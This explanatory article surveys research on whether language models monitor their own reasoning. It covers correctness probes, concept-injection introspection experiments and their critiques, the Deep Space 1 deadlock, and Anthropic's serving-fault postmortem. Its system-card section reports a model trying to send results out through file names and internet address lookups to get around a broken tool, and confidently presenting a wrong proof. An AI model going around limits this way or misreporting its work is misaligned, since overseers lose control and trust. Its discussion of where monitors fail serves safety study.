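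They also argue, less convincingly, that the two signals are independent because the weights of the probe for verdicts were almost perpendicular to those of a probe for knowledge. But probes with perpendicular weights can give nearly identical scores. Suppose two activations always have almost the same value. A probe that reads only the first has weights (1, 0), and one that reads only the second has weights (0, 1). These weights are perpendicular, yet the probes agree on almost every answer. Independence depends on how the activations vary together, which the angle between the weights does not show.

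A monitor that detects difficulty is still useful. A delivery company can use it to choose which plans a person should check, provided the company doesn't treat an alarm as evidence of a particular fault. The monitor may even catch consistent errors. If a model is always wrong about some subject, those answers are marked wrong in the answer key, and the probe can be trained to flag the subject.

### Questions of a new kind

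Engineers usually want a monitor for questions they have no labels for, so they have to train it on labeled data from another task. The AUROCs below are for probes and classifiers trained on one task and tested on another.

| Study and what it predicts | Tested on | Trained on the same task | Trained on another task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, right or wrong answer | GSM8K | 0.82 | 0.83 (MATH), 0.77 (KnowLogic) |
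| Zhang and colleagues, right or wrong answer | KnowLogic | 0.67 | 0.63 (MATH), 0.56 (GSM8K) |
| Zhao and colleagues, right or wrong step | Arithmetic | 0.92 | 0.70 (logic), 0.55 (GSM8K) |
| Zhao and colleagues, right or wrong step | GSM8K | 0.70 | 0.57 (arithmetic), 0.44 (logic) |
| Kumaran and colleagues, the model's verdict | Trivia | 0.99 | 0.93 (sentence relations) |
| Kumaran and colleagues, the model's verdict | Sentence relations | 0.87 | 0.59 (trivia) |

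Signals carry over well between two sets of mathematics problems but often poorly between mathematics and logic. A signal that carries over in one direction may not carry over in the other, as the last two rows show. The signal for fixable errors did not carry over, with AUROCs of 0.55 and 0.48.

A probe can rank answers well on a new dataset and still give poorly calibrated probabilities. Zhang and colleagues' probe trained on KnowLogic's logic puzzles ranked answers to AIME problems slightly better than a probe trained on AIME did, but its probabilities were off by 31 percentage points on average. An engineer who set an alarm threshold using the logic puzzles would get very different hit and false-alarm rates on AIME, and would need labeled AIME answers to find out.

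Training a classifier on a mixture of tasks is only a partial remedy. Zhao and colleagues' classifier trained on all three tasks matched the specialised ones on arithmetic and GSM8K, with AUROCs of 0.91 and 0.71, but scored 0.65 on logic, where the specialised classifier scored 0.76. A mixture also helps only with the kinds of question it includes. If errors look different in each domain, as Zhao and colleagues conclude, a company that gives its delivery agent a new type of task will need new labelled examples before it can trust the monitor.

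### Signals that the model may not use

Finding a signal in a network's activations does not show that the network uses it. Zhang and colleagues conclude that reasoning models encode whether an answer is right but do not fully use this information, because they continue checking after a probe assigns a high probability that the answer is right. The extra checking could have another cause, such as training that rewarded long chains of thought and so led models to recheck their work whatever their internal estimate.

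Kumaran and colleagues tested this more directly by scrambling the answer that Gemma was supposed to judge, which almost eliminated Gemma's ability to detect errors. When they restored the original activations at the line break after the answer, about 74% of that ability returned. Restoring them at two later positions made no difference, even though probes could also read Gemma's verdict from the activations there.

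A probe may also measure something other than what its name suggests. In *Decomposing and Steering Functional Metacognition in Large Language Models*, Li, Bai and colleagues (2026) trained probes for six "functional metacognitive states" in four Qwen models and one Llama model. The states include awareness of being evaluated, self-assessed capability, perceived risk and computational effort. None of the probes detects mistakes. The training labels came from the instructions in the prompt, which told the model, for instance, that it was either a mathematical expert or a small model that often makes mistakes.

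The probes' average accuracy rose from 63% for the smallest Qwen model to nearly 100% for the one with 30 billion parameters. But the probes may only be detecting the wording of the instructions. In the 30-billion-parameter model, the probe for effort was already perfectly accurate after the first layer, before the network had done much processing. Li and colleagues respond that their probes also worked on a new set of questions, but those questions came with the same instructions. The test sets for the largest Qwen model and the Llama model also seem to have been tiny, because every accuracy reported for them is a multiple of one seventh.

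To see whether the states influence behaviour, they added each probe's direction to the model's activations, a technique called steering. Steering the 14-billion-parameter model from low to high self-assessed capability raised its accuracy on GSM8K from 25% to 44%, but this was only a change from 4 to 7 correct answers out of 16. In the 30-billion-parameter model, accuracy fell slightly. They give the audience's expertise as an example of a signal that probes can read but models don't use. Steering it had almost no effect in four of the five models, but in the largest it caused a considerable shift in the opposite direction from what they expected.

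A probe can be useful even if the model doesn't use the signal it reads. An engineer can attach a probe to the delivery agent and have a separate program hold back any plan with a high error score. The probe is then part of a meta level that people have added, and they have to provide the labels, the threshold and the response. But a model monitors its own reasoning only if the signal influences what the model does. Reading activations can't establish that influence, so the dispute over whether models introspect depends on experiments that change the activations.

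## Experiments that tamper with a model's internal states

Changing a model's activations is a stronger test of self-monitoring than reading them. Researchers run the model on the same text with and without the change and compare its reports about itself. Because the text is identical, a consistent difference between the reports must come from the change. The researchers also know what they changed, and at which layer and token, so they can mark each report right or wrong, as Kennedy could with the faults she injected into a symbolic program. Reports can't be checked this way in ordinary use, because nobody knows exactly what a large network is representing at a given moment.

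### Injecting a concept

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested nine Claude models at Anthropic, the company that makes them. The experiment, first published in 2025, starts by making a vector for a concept such as bread. Lindsey gave the model the request "Tell me about bread" and recorded its activations at one layer, on the last token before the reply. Subtracting the average activations for the same request about other words leaves a list of numbers, v, that represents bread. During the test, a program adds this vector to the activations h at that layer:

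h′ = h + αv,

where α is the strength of the injection. If the activations were (3, 1) for bread and (1, 2) on average for other words, v would be (2, −1). Injecting it at strength 2 would turn activations of (0.5, 0.5) into (4.5, −1.5). The later layers then process these numbers as if the network had computed them itself.

The prompt tells the model that a researcher can inject "thoughts" into its mind and will do so on half the trials. It then asks whether the model detects an injected thought and, if so, what it is about. The injection begins just before this question and continues throughout the reply.

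Another language model graded the replies. A reply counted as a success only if it was coherent, said there was an injected thought, named the right concept, and reported the injection before mentioning the concept. The order matters because a vector for bread makes a model more likely to write about bread, and the model could then infer the injection from its own text. In one failed trial, the model denied detecting anything, began to describe its mental state, wrote "amphitheaters" mid-sentence, and only then reported an injection.

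Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 did best. Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength. No production model reported an injection in 100 trials without one. The true false-alarm rate may still be above zero, because a monitor with a 3% rate would have about a 5% chance of raising none in 100 trials.

Success peaked when Lindsey injected the vector about two thirds of the way through the network, at a strength of 2 or 4. Weaker injections usually went unnoticed. Stronger ones took over the reply. For example, a vector for dust led the model to describe a speck of dust. The strongest injections produced garbled text, so severe damage disables self-reporting along with the model's other abilities. The 20% success rate is the best result from a search over layers and strengths, and most settings did worse.

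Injections might simply push the model towards answering "yes", but Opus 4.1 did not say yes more often when Lindsey injected the same vectors while asking unrelated questions whose answer is no. The model might also claim an injection so that it can talk about the injected concept, such as bread. But it still detected injections in 18% of 50 trials when the prompt invited it to discuss any concept it liked if it detected nothing.

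### Labels made from a model's own activations

A different design teaches a model by example to answer questions about its own activations. Researchers don't have to change the activations, and they can check the model's answers because they compute the correct ones from the activations. Li Ji-An and colleagues introduced this design in 2025, and *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) describes and re-examines it.

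Ji-An and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct first-person sentences, some of which describe wrongdoing, such as telling a crying baby that one hates her. They scored each sentence from the model's activations, using either a probe trained to detect wrongdoing or the position along a principal component, a direction in which activations vary a great deal from sentence to sentence. They then split the scores into two groups and labelled each sentence with its group. After reading a series of labelled sentences, the model predicted the label of a new one much better than chance, which Ji-An and colleagues took as evidence that it could monitor its own activations.

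*Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models* (Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues, 2026) applied the design to conflicting beliefs. The researchers might tell a model that an encyclopedia gives New York as the capital of France, then ask it for the capital. The model reasons in writing before it answers, and the researchers measure how strongly its activations represent "Paris" and "New York" as it reasons.

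To do this, they copy the activations for one generated token at one layer and use them to replace the activations for "x" in a separate run of the model on the sentence "Sure, I'll tell you about x". They try the replacement at several layers of the second run. The token and layer they copied from score 1 if any continuation mentions Paris, and 0 otherwise. The "belief dominance" of Paris is the average score over all tokens and layers. For example, 5 tokens and 80 layers give 400 scores, and if 120 of them are 1, the dominance is 0.3.

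Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues also changed the activations to strengthen one of the two beliefs, which steered the final answer as intended in 67% to 85% of cases. The measured states therefore affect what the model does. To test whether the model can report these states, they sorted the dominance values into three levels and gave it 30 labelled examples. The model then predicted the level for new prompts, often with accuracy well above chance.

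### Privileged access

If a model can work out such labels from the text, it can predict them without access to its activations. Under the condition that Singh and colleagues call privileged access, a report must depend on internal states in a way that the input alone can't explain. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) sets a similar standard, under which introspection must be more reliable than any method an outsider could use with as little computation. A delivery agent that rates its plan as risky because the plan has twenty stops fails this standard, since anyone can count the stops.

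Singh and colleagues shuffled the labels "wrong" and "not wrong" among the sentences before training the probe. The new probe still computes a definite score from the activations, so a model with full access to them could learn to predict it. But the score no longer corresponds to the sentences' meaning. The model's accuracy fell almost to what it would get by always guessing the more common label.

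For the principal components, classifiers trained on the input embeddings (the numbers that represent each token before the first layer has processed it) predicted the labels at least as well as the model did.

In the belief experiment, the classifiers received the embeddings of two names, such as "France" and "Rome" or "Paris" and "Rome". They had no access to the rest of the prompt, including how it presented the false claim. Random guessing among the three levels would be right a third of the time.

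| Model and belief | Model's own predictions | Classifier given the subject and the false answer | Classifier given both answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B, true answer | 46% | 50% | 49% |
| Llama 3 70B, false answer | 54% | 55% | 57% |
| Gemma 3 27B, true answer | 48% | 57% | 55% |
| Gemma 3 27B, false answer | 42% | 50% | 48% |

Singh and colleagues suggest that the classifiers pick up simple properties such as how common a name is, which affects both how well a model recalls a fact and how easily a prompt can override it. The table shows that these clues were available, which undermines the claim that the models must have consulted their activations. It doesn't show that the models used the clues, because the classifiers learned from half of a set of 900 examples, while the models had 30.

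The shuffled labels are weaker evidence that models have no access to their internal states. A person who can tell when they are unsure still can't report the activity of an arbitrary group of their neurons, and a direction fitted to random labels is similarly arbitrary. A model might have access only to the states that matter for its work. Singh and colleagues accept that a better version of the design could still demonstrate privileged access.

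### Second-order computation and the gaslight control

Concept injection doesn't have this problem, because the text is the same with or without an injection. Singh and colleagues agree that it meets the privileged access condition by design. They argue that introspection in a strong sense also requires second-order computation, in which the report comes from a representation about the model's own processing, such as "my normal state was changed".

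Suppose that injections make the activations larger, and that large activations directly make the model more likely to output "my activations were altered". The reports would be accurate and would depend on the internal state, but nothing in the network would represent that state as the model's own. A model can also have privileged access without second-order computation. For example, it could predict how it would answer a question by silently working out the answer, which only requires solving the question.

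Singh and colleagues have no direct test for second-order computation, partly because philosophers disagree about what makes one state represent another. Their experiment tests whether a model's reports respond specifically to injections or to anything irregular. Lindsey's trials could not distinguish these possibilities because injections were the only irregularity. Singh and colleagues therefore added a "gaslight" condition, in which they open the prompt with lines such as "You are obsessed with poetry" and inject nothing.

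The models first had only two options, injection or no injection. Gemma 3 27B reported an injection in none of the normal trials, 11% of the injected trials and 49% of the gaslight trials. For the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 20%, 36% and 33%. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B reproduced Lindsey's pattern of few false alarms and a fair number of detections, but they also often mistook gaslight trials for injections. Qwen2.5-72B almost never reported an injection under any condition.

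The models also had trouble when they could choose a manipulated prompt as a third option. The results for Llama-3.1-70B depended on the wording of the question. With one wording, it mostly chose injection and was close to chance. With another, it answered as follows:

| What the researchers did | Model reports nothing | Model reports an injection | Model reports a manipulated prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
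| Nothing | 66% | 12% | 22% |
| Injected a concept | 22% | 40% | 38% |
| Manipulated the prompt | 55% | 17% | 28% |

These answers contain some information about the cause. When the model reported any manipulation, it named injection in 52% of the injected trials and 38% of the gaslight trials. But it was about as likely to attribute an injection to the prompt as to identify it correctly, so its reports do not reliably show the cause.

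The experiment also has limits. Researchers outside Anthropic can't change the activations of the Claude models, so Singh and colleagues could not test the models that Lindsey had found best at this task. They injected vectors into each open model at the layer where it detected them most accurately. For Llama-3.1-70B this was layer 2 of 80, whereas Opus 4.1 did best about two thirds of the way through. A vector added at layer 2 passes through almost the entire network, much as a change to the input words would, which may make the two unusually hard to tell apart.

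The text of a gaslight prompt also gives the model a reason to say that someone has put a thought in its mind. A model could answer "yes" in both kinds of trial through different mechanisms, one that detects injections and one that draws this conclusion from the prompt. The control therefore shows that Lindsey's design can't establish that models detect injections specifically, but not that both kinds of trial trigger the same mechanism.

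### Detecting an anomaly without identifying it

Even when a model correctly reports an injection, it may fail to identify the injected concept. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated Lindsey's experiment with 821 concepts on two of the largest open models. Qwen3-235B detected up to 54% of injections, depending on the layer, but correctly named at most 14% of the concepts. For Llama 3.1 405B, the highest rates were 32% and 13%. These percentages exclude garbled and off-topic replies.

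When Qwen detected an injection but named the wrong concept, it guessed "apple" 75% of the time. Its other wrong guesses also tended to be concrete, pleasant things. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that models detect only that something is unusual. On this account, a model sometimes names the right concept because the injected vector makes it more likely to write that word, as the vector would in any conversation.

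The wrong guesses alone don't prove this, since they come only from trials in which any access to the concept had failed. A second experiment provides better evidence. Before asking the question, the researchers replaced the model's reply to the instructions with the injected word, for instance "Bread" instead of "Ok". This raised the rate of correct naming more than the rate of detection at every layer. In Qwen, the largest gain in naming was from 6% to 24%, and the largest gain in detection was from 23% to 34%. Putting the word in the text without injecting anything produced no false alarms.

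Lederman and Mahowald also found a bias toward agreeing with strange suggestions, which Lindsey's unrelated questions had not revealed. When they asked Qwen whether a different model had received an injection, at many layers it said yes as often as when they asked about Qwen itself. At one of the better layers, it claimed to feel as though it had hands in 29% of trials, and in 16% it agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. At such layers it reported injections into itself more often than it agreed with any of these other suggestions, so the bias doesn't explain the whole effect. Still, a detection rate from a single prompt may partly measure how readily a model agrees with strange suggestions after an injection.

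### How one model detects an injection

In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), including Lindsey, looked for the computation that produces these reports in Gemma 3 27B. They divided the network's activity into features using transcoders, which Zhao and colleagues had used to find faulty reasoning steps.

They found "gate" features in the later layers that push the model towards "no" by default. An injected vector activates other features just after the point of injection, and these "evidence carriers" reduce the activity of the gates. There are hundreds of thousands of evidence carriers, each responding to changes in its own direction, and no small group of them is essential. Once the gates' activity is low enough, the model can answer "yes".

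The researchers tested this by changing the gates. Resetting 200 of them to the values they would have had without an injection cut detection from 39.5% to 10.1%. In a separate test, they made the model begin its reply by affirming an injection, so that it had to name a concept. Resetting the gates reduced correct naming only from 57.7% to 46.2%, so detection and naming seem to depend on largely separate mechanisms. Copying the gates' values from injected runs into normal ones made the model report injections that had not happened in up to 25.1% of trials, so a disturbance in the monitoring mechanism is enough to cause a false alarm.

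The results also count against a simple bias towards "yes". Macar and colleagues took pairs of concepts that the model usually detected, and injected the difference between their vectors in both directions. In 23.3% of pairs, the difference vector and its exact opposite each triggered detection, which could not happen if the model responded to a single direction in the activations.

This ability seems to develop during the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Before that training, Gemma reported an injection about 40% of the time, whether or not there was one. In another model, OLMo-3.1-32B, the ability appeared after developers trained it on pairs of better and worse answers, but not after they trained it only to imitate good ones. None of this training was meant to teach either model to detect injections.

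A circuit that collects signs of deviation and overrides a default "no" fits Lindsey's earlier suggestion that models detect anomalies. It doesn't settle whether anything in the network represents the deviation as a fact about the model's own processing. The work includes no gaslight trials because it predates the critique by Singh and colleagues, who cite it as a first step towards the kind of evidence they want. Measuring whether a gaslight prompt suppresses the same gates would show whether the two kinds of trial share a mechanism.

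### An alarm doesn't have to be introspection

For catching reasoning breakdowns, whether a model's alarms coincide with failures matters more than whether the model introspects. Like the metacognitive loop, a detector that responds only to unusually large activations could be useful even if it doesn't identify the cause.

If a delivery agent mistakes a manipulated prompt for an injected thought, a person should still review its plan. The mistake becomes harmful when the agent tries to repair the problem itself, because it may choose a repair that doesn't work. For example, it might delete a suspicious line from the prompt when a memory fault has corrupted the activations, or restart the model while the line is still there.

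The measured detection rates are also low for an alarm. Suppose 20 of an agent's 1,000 plans are faulty. If the agent detects 20% of the faulty plans and wrongly flags 3% of the sound ones, it will raise about 4 real alarms and 29 false ones. One hundred trials without a false alarm don't firmly rule out a 3% false-alarm rate. If the rate really is zero, even 20% detection would be valuable, because every alarm would be real.

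Detection also depends on what is injected. Gemma detected 97% of injections of "trees" but none of "monuments". Opus 4.1 detected no random vectors until they were about as strong as a concept vector at strength 8, and even then it detected only 9 in 100. An average detection rate is therefore a poor guide to whether a model will detect an untested disturbance.

A model's answers may understate how much it detects internally. At injection strength 2, Gemma's detection rate rose from 10.8% to 63.8% after the researchers removed a direction associated with refusing requests, while false alarms rose from 0% to 7.3%. Lederman and Mahowald found traces of detection even in trials where the model's answer was "no". In the middle layers, the odds of "yes" over "no" were often 10 to 1,000 times higher than without an injection, before later layers suppressed them. Monitoring those layers might therefore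 detect injections better than asking the model.

Training can also make models better at reporting injected concepts. Macar and colleagues added one learned vector to Gemma's activations, which raised detection by about 75 percentage points on concepts not used in training, without adding false alarms. They also cite work by Rivera and Africa in which light retraining let a model detect up to 95.5% of injections. But both methods used injected concepts as training examples, so they may make models very good at detecting injected concepts without helping them detect reasoning errors.

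### Does an injected concept resemble a reasoning failure?

An injected concept, such as bread, is unrelated to the conversation, and the experimenter sets the vector's strength so that the model has a chance to notice it. The prompt also tells the model what to look for and that there is an even chance of finding it. When Lindsey asked Opus 4.1 only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, its replies suggested awareness of the injection in just 2 of 50 injected trials.

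Reasoning errors usually arise from the context. If a customer record gives the pharmacy's old address, the network should produce activations that represent that address, so a detector of unusual activations would not flag them. An invalid step may also look normal if the model often makes that kind of mistake. Zhao and colleagues found that wrong steps mostly resembled some of the right ones, which suggests that a monitor that looks for anomalies would struggle to detect them. Such a monitor would also tend to flag correct reasoning about an unfamiliar problem.

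Injection more closely resembles some other failures, such as a hardware fault that corrupts activations or an attacker who alters them. These are real risks, but they differ from a model drawing the wrong conclusion with its activations intact.

In another of Lindsey's experiments, the model read a sentence and had to give the word that came to mind, but the researchers replaced its reply with an unrelated word, such as "bread". When asked whether it had meant to say that, the model usually called it an accident. The researchers then repeated the trial but injected the vector for "bread" into the activations for the sentence, before the reply. This time, Opus 4.1 often accepted the word as its own and sometimes invented a reason for it. Injecting the vector after the reply did not have this effect.

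The model therefore seems to compare what it wrote with what its activations had made it likely to write. This consistency check could catch a slip, such as an improbable token picked by random sampling, but not a mistake that the activations already favored. The injection created the second case by making the activations agree with the wrong word, and the check passed.

A test of whether a model can detect its own reasoning errors would have to insert a state that is wrong but not out of place. For example, researchers could take two runs of the bike-trip problem, one in which the model correctly calculates the distance as 25 miles and one in which it wrongly gets 40, and copy the activations for the wrong result into the correct run. The inserted activations would have a natural size and fit the topic. If the model detected them much more often than it raised false alarms, its ability to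 detect injections would probably extend to some reasoning errors. If it carried on from 40, that ability would be of little use for catching such errors.

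## Breakdowns observed in operation

Researchers running an experiment choose the fault and know when it begins, but when a system fails during training or in real use, people first have to discover that something is wrong. The record of such a failure often shows which of the system's own checks raised an alarm.

### A spacecraft program that stopped in the middle of its plan

In May 1999, NASA let an AI program called Remote Agent control Deep Space 1, a probe more than 100 million kilometres from Earth. Operators gave the program goals, such as running the ion engine for at most 12 hours, instead of a list of timed commands. A planner turned the goals into a plan, an executive sent the commands to carry it out, and a diagnosis program called Livingstone checked how the hardware responded.

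*Remote Agent Experiment* (Bernard, Dorais and colleagues, 2000) explains how Livingstone worked. Livingstone had a model of how each component behaves when it is on, off or broken in some way. Whenever the executive sent a command, Livingstone predicted the sensor readings. If the actual readings differed, it searched for the most likely combination of component states consistent with them. This method combined an expectation check with a consistency check and could identify faults that no sensor measured directly.

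Livingstone could also recommend repairs, such as resetting a device or repeating a command. If no repair worked, the executive abandoned the plan, put the spacecraft into standby and requested a new one from the planner. Operators tested this by simulating a camera switch that was stuck on. The agent tried several times to turn the camera off, then made a new plan in which the camera stayed on.

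A real fault appeared the next morning. *Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment* (Nayak, Bernard and colleagues, 1999) reports that at around 7:00 on 18 May it became apparent that the agent had not commanded the ion engine to stop. The plan was no longer advancing, although data from the probe suggested that the agent and the spacecraft were otherwise healthy.

Two processes in the executive were each waiting for a signal that only the other could send, which is known as a deadlock. Havelund, Lowry and colleagues, in *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight*, trace it to a few lines of code. One process, A in the table, used a counter to see whether a new signal had arrived from the other, B. If the counter had not changed, A went to sleep until the next signal. The error occurred when a signal arrived between these two actions:

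| Step | Process A | Process B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Finds that the counter has not changed | Still working |
| 2 | Has decided to sleep but is not yet asleep | Sends a signal, then waits for A |
| 3 | Sleeps until the next signal | Still waiting for A |

The remedy is to make steps 1 and 3 a critical section, a stretch of code that other processes can't interrupt.

Livingstone's models described the spacecraft's hardware and probably did not cover the executive's own processes. The engine was running, as the last command required, so the sensor readings would have matched the predictions. Livingstone had no prediction for a command that the executive never sent. Even a correct diagnosis might not have helped, because Livingstone reported to the executive and relied on it to carry out repairs. *Computer Program Assumes Spacecraft Command*, from JPL, the NASA laboratory that ran the mission,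 explains that the agent would wait for help from Earth if a problem was too serious. The deadlocked executive was also waiting, but it had not detected a problem, so it had not first put the spacecraft into standby.

Unlike Livingstone, people on the ground knew when to expect each of the agent's actions, because they had a file of predicted times. The agent also sent a message to Earth for every significant event. From these messages they could tell that the agent was still running, that it had not abandoned the plan and that it had not merely failed to send one command. They queried the executive through its low-level commands before they changed anything, and by late afternoon they had found the cause. Rayman (1999), in *Dr. Marc Rayman's Mission Log*, adds that a back-up command, which the agent had issued when it turned the engine on, shut the engine down without any diagnosis of the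 fault.

The ground team's expectations had also produced a false alarm the day before. The team became worried when the planner's search took a different path from the one in rehearsals. They then found that the spacecraft had a different file of target asteroids, so the planner was correctly solving a slightly different problem.

### The same mistake in a consistency checker

The deadlock had not occurred in more than 300 hours of system-level testing on the ground. It depended on the exact timing of two processes, which ordinary tests don't control. A model checker avoids this problem by checking every possible order of events in a simplified version of a program.

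Havelund and colleagues had applied this method to another part of the executive in 1997. They found the same kind of error in a background process that compared a record of the conditions running tasks relied on with a record of the conditions that currently held. If the records began to disagree just after the process had committed to sleeping, it missed the disagreement. The kind of error that later stopped the agent in space had already appeared in one of the agent's consistency checks. Engineers wrote the code that failed in flight after the 1997 study ended.

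The model checker needed at most 20 seconds for each version of the problem, but building the simplified program took about 12 person-weeks. After the flight, the same group needed only a weekend to find the deadlock. They knew it involved communication between the planner and the executive, and some of them recognised the pattern from 1997. Model checking a simplified program can miss errors in the details left out, but here it found a mistake that neither thousands of ground runs nor the agent's own monitoring had revealed.

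The engineers also wrote a correction, but the mission did not send it to the spacecraft because there was too little time to test it. Instead, the team designed a six-hour run that night and carried it out on Friday with the faulty code still in place. The deadlock did not recur, but a message confirming a change in the ion engine's state never reached the agent. The agent rightly stopped the engine's start-up sequence, but its record of the engine no longer matched the engine's actual state. Bernard and colleagues say that resending sensor values at regular intervals would have prevented this. The team had known that lost messages could mislead the agent, but considered this remedy outside the scope of the experiment. The mismatch was harmless, and the agent met all its test objectives over the two runs.

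### Faulty servers behind a working model

In August and early September 2025, three software faults in the systems that run Claude made some of its answers worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes them in unusual detail for an AI company:

| Fault | Effect | Models affected | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong routing, from 5 August | Requests went to servers set up for much longer texts | Sonnet 4 | Fix deployed from 4 September |
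| Corrupted output, from 25 August | Unlikely tokens received high probabilities, for example Thai characters in English answers | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 | Reversed on 2 September |
| Lost tokens, from late August | The software sometimes discarded the most probable next token | Haiku 3.5, possibly Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 | Reversed from 4 September |

The routing fault initially affected about 0.8% of requests to Sonnet 4. On 29 August, a routine change to how the system distributed requests among servers increased this share, which peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during this period had at least one request sent to the wrong type of server. Even at a 0.8% failure rate, someone who sends 45 requests has a 30% chance of at least one failure if the failures are independent. In practice, the failures clustered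 because a conversation that reached a wrong server tended to stay there, so some users were affected much more than others.

Anthropic tests changes with benchmarks, spot checks and a trial on a small group before a full release. It concedes that these evaluations did not capture the problems users were reporting, and that it had relied too heavily on noisy tests. A benchmark is likely to miss a fault that affects only some requests. Suppose a fault lowers accuracy from 80% to 60% on the requests it affects. If it affects 0.8% of them, overall accuracy falls by 0.16 percentage points. The score on a benchmark of 500 questions typically varies by about 1.8 points by chance, so the drop would go unnoticed. Even if the fault affected 16% of requests, accuracy would fall by only 3.2 points, which could still easily be mistaken for chance variation. A benchmark can also detect a routing fault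 only if its questions are routed the same way as users' requests.

Another reason, according to Anthropic, is that Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes. A model that writes a wrong word and then corrects it may still reach the right final answer, and a benchmark that scores only final answers will count this as a success. Self-correction helped users but made the fault harder for engineers to detect. Evaluations that also counted self-corrections might have revealed the problem earlier.

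The postmortem mentions no warning from the models. A model can read a stray Thai word in its own answer, but it has no information about which server is running it. The discarded tokens are a more promising case for self-monitoring, because the network had computed the right probabilities before the software dropped the most likely token. Lindsey found that Claude models often disowned a word when their earlier activations had not made it likely. A similar check might flag some of these errors as slips, though it would not identify a fault in the token-selection software.

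That fault was also difficult to diagnose. Different parts of the calculation used numbers with different precision and could produce different results for which token was most probable. A temporary fix from December 2024 had been hiding an underlying error in the method for quickly finding the most probable tokens. When engineers removed the fix in August, the underlying error began to affect answers. It came and went depending on which operations ran before or after the method and whether debugging tools were on.

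Users began to complain in early August, but at first Anthropic could not distinguish their reports from the usual variation in feedback. By late August, the complaints had become frequent and persistent enough to prompt an investigation. They helped Anthropic notice a problem but gave little help in finding its cause. Different faults produced different symptoms, and many users had no trouble at all, so the reports seemed to contradict one another. When complaints rose sharply on 29 August, engineers did not immediately connect them with a change they had made that day. Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read.

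Reports remained important after the first corrections. On 4 September, engineers reversed the change that had caused the lost tokens for Haiku 3.5. They then saw complaints about Opus 3 that fitted the same fault, and reversed the change there on 12 September. That evening, Anthropic wrote in its public incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), that it saw no ongoing issues. According to the postmortem, however, the routing correction did not reach all of Anthropic's own platform and Google's until 16 September, or all of Amazon's until 18 September.

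Anthropic has since added a test for unexpected characters and plans to run quality evaluations continuously on the systems that serve users. It has also developed evaluations that more reliably distinguish working versions of its software from broken ones. Developing them is similar to fault seeding, because it tests whether an evaluation can detect a known fault.

### 847 attempts with a broken tool

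A language model can write that it is failing and still keep going. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a report on the model's abilities and risks, describes a case in which the model needed a command-line tool to answer a simple question, but the tool returned no output. The model made 847 attempts to get around this, including writing results into file names and trying to send them out through internet address lookups. In its code comments, it described its efforts as desperate. It eventually wrote and rewrote an apology for being unable to answer.

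Anthropic's researchers also tracked directions in the model's activations that they associate with words for emotions. The signal for "frustrated" peaked early, as the first dozen commands failed, while the signal for "desperate" rose gradually over the following attempts. These signals suggest that information about the repeated failures was present in the activations long before the model stopped, though they do not establish that the model felt anything.

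A program that counts repeated phrases might have missed this loop, because the model kept trying new methods. A limit on the number of failed commands would have caught it. Engineers could also use the early frustration signal, but only if it rarely rises on difficult tasks that the model goes on to solve, and the system card does not report a test of this.

Another transcript shows a weakness of these signals. The model had to prove an inequality that could not be proved as stated. It quickly recognized that the problem was underspecified, but tried to prove it anyway. It wrote that it was stuck and claimed to give up, but continued. The signal for "desperate" rose during these attempts and fell when the model settled for a trivial case in which it set the free variables to zero. The model then went over this approach 56 times, and the signal rose again when it briefly doubted that the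 approach would work. Towards the end, the signals for "hopeful" and "satisfied" rose as the model confidently presented its proof, which was wrong. A monitor based on these signals would have reported less cause for concern just as the model was about to give a wrong answer.

Anthropic reports that researchers sometimes used signs of negative emotion to find and correct badly framed training tasks. The model could not change the tasks itself and could only keep working on them.

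### Calculating 24 and writing 48

During the training of Claude Opus 4.6, reviewers found cases in which the model kept switching between two answers, a behavior Anthropic calls "answer thrashing". In one example from the model's *System Card* (2026), the model is finding the area S of a triangle and reaches the equation −S/2 = −12, which gives S = 24. It writes 48, works out that the answer is 24, then states 48 as its final answer.

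The model flags the mismatch almost at once, writing "I keep writing 48 by accident." It apologises and gives 48 again. It then states that the answer is 24, notes that it has typed 48 once more, and suggests that a demon has possessed it. At the end, it again derives 24 correctly but puts 48 in the final answer box.

The stored answer for this training problem was incorrectly given as 48, so the model had received a higher reward for writing 48 than for writing the correct answer. Anthropic concludes that the model had memorised 48 and that this conflicted with its calculation.

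Evidence from inside the network supports this explanation. The researchers used an attribution graph, which estimates how features in the network influence an output, to trace the answer 48 to a feature they call "say 48". This feature was active while the network processed the problem statement, before it had calculated anything. They also applied an activation oracle, a tool that describes activations in words, to a token in the problem. It described a familiar geometry problem whose standard answer is 48. Neither method is fully reliable, and Anthropic reports these results for only one transcript, but the results agree with each other and with the known error in the training label.

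In this transcript, the monitoring worked much better than the control. The model's text correctly identified the conflict between its calculation and its stated answer, and which of the two was wrong, but the next answer was still 48. In Nelson and Narens's terms, information reached the meta level, but the meta level could not change the process it was monitoring. Backtracking often helps reasoning models because a new attempt can turn out differently. Here, the problem statement was in the input on every attempt, so the memorised answer could influence the model each time.

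The model did not need privileged access to detect the problem, because its input included everything it had written. Its explanations, accidental typing and possession, were wrong. The actual cause was a training label that appeared nowhere in the text. The monitoring was also imperfect, because the model sometimes accepted 48 to move on.

A separate program could have supplied some of the missing control by comparing the last calculated value with the boxed answer and withholding the answer if they differed. This check would not have shown which number was right, but the program would not have shared the model's tendency to write 48.

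Anthropic later saw thrashing again while training Claude Mythos Preview, including on variable names in code, where no wrong answer label was involved, so it now attributes the behaviour more broadly to memorised sequences. In most cases, the model eventually recovered and completed its task or gave the user the right answer. Occasionally it gave up and returned an empty result, such as a list with no entries.

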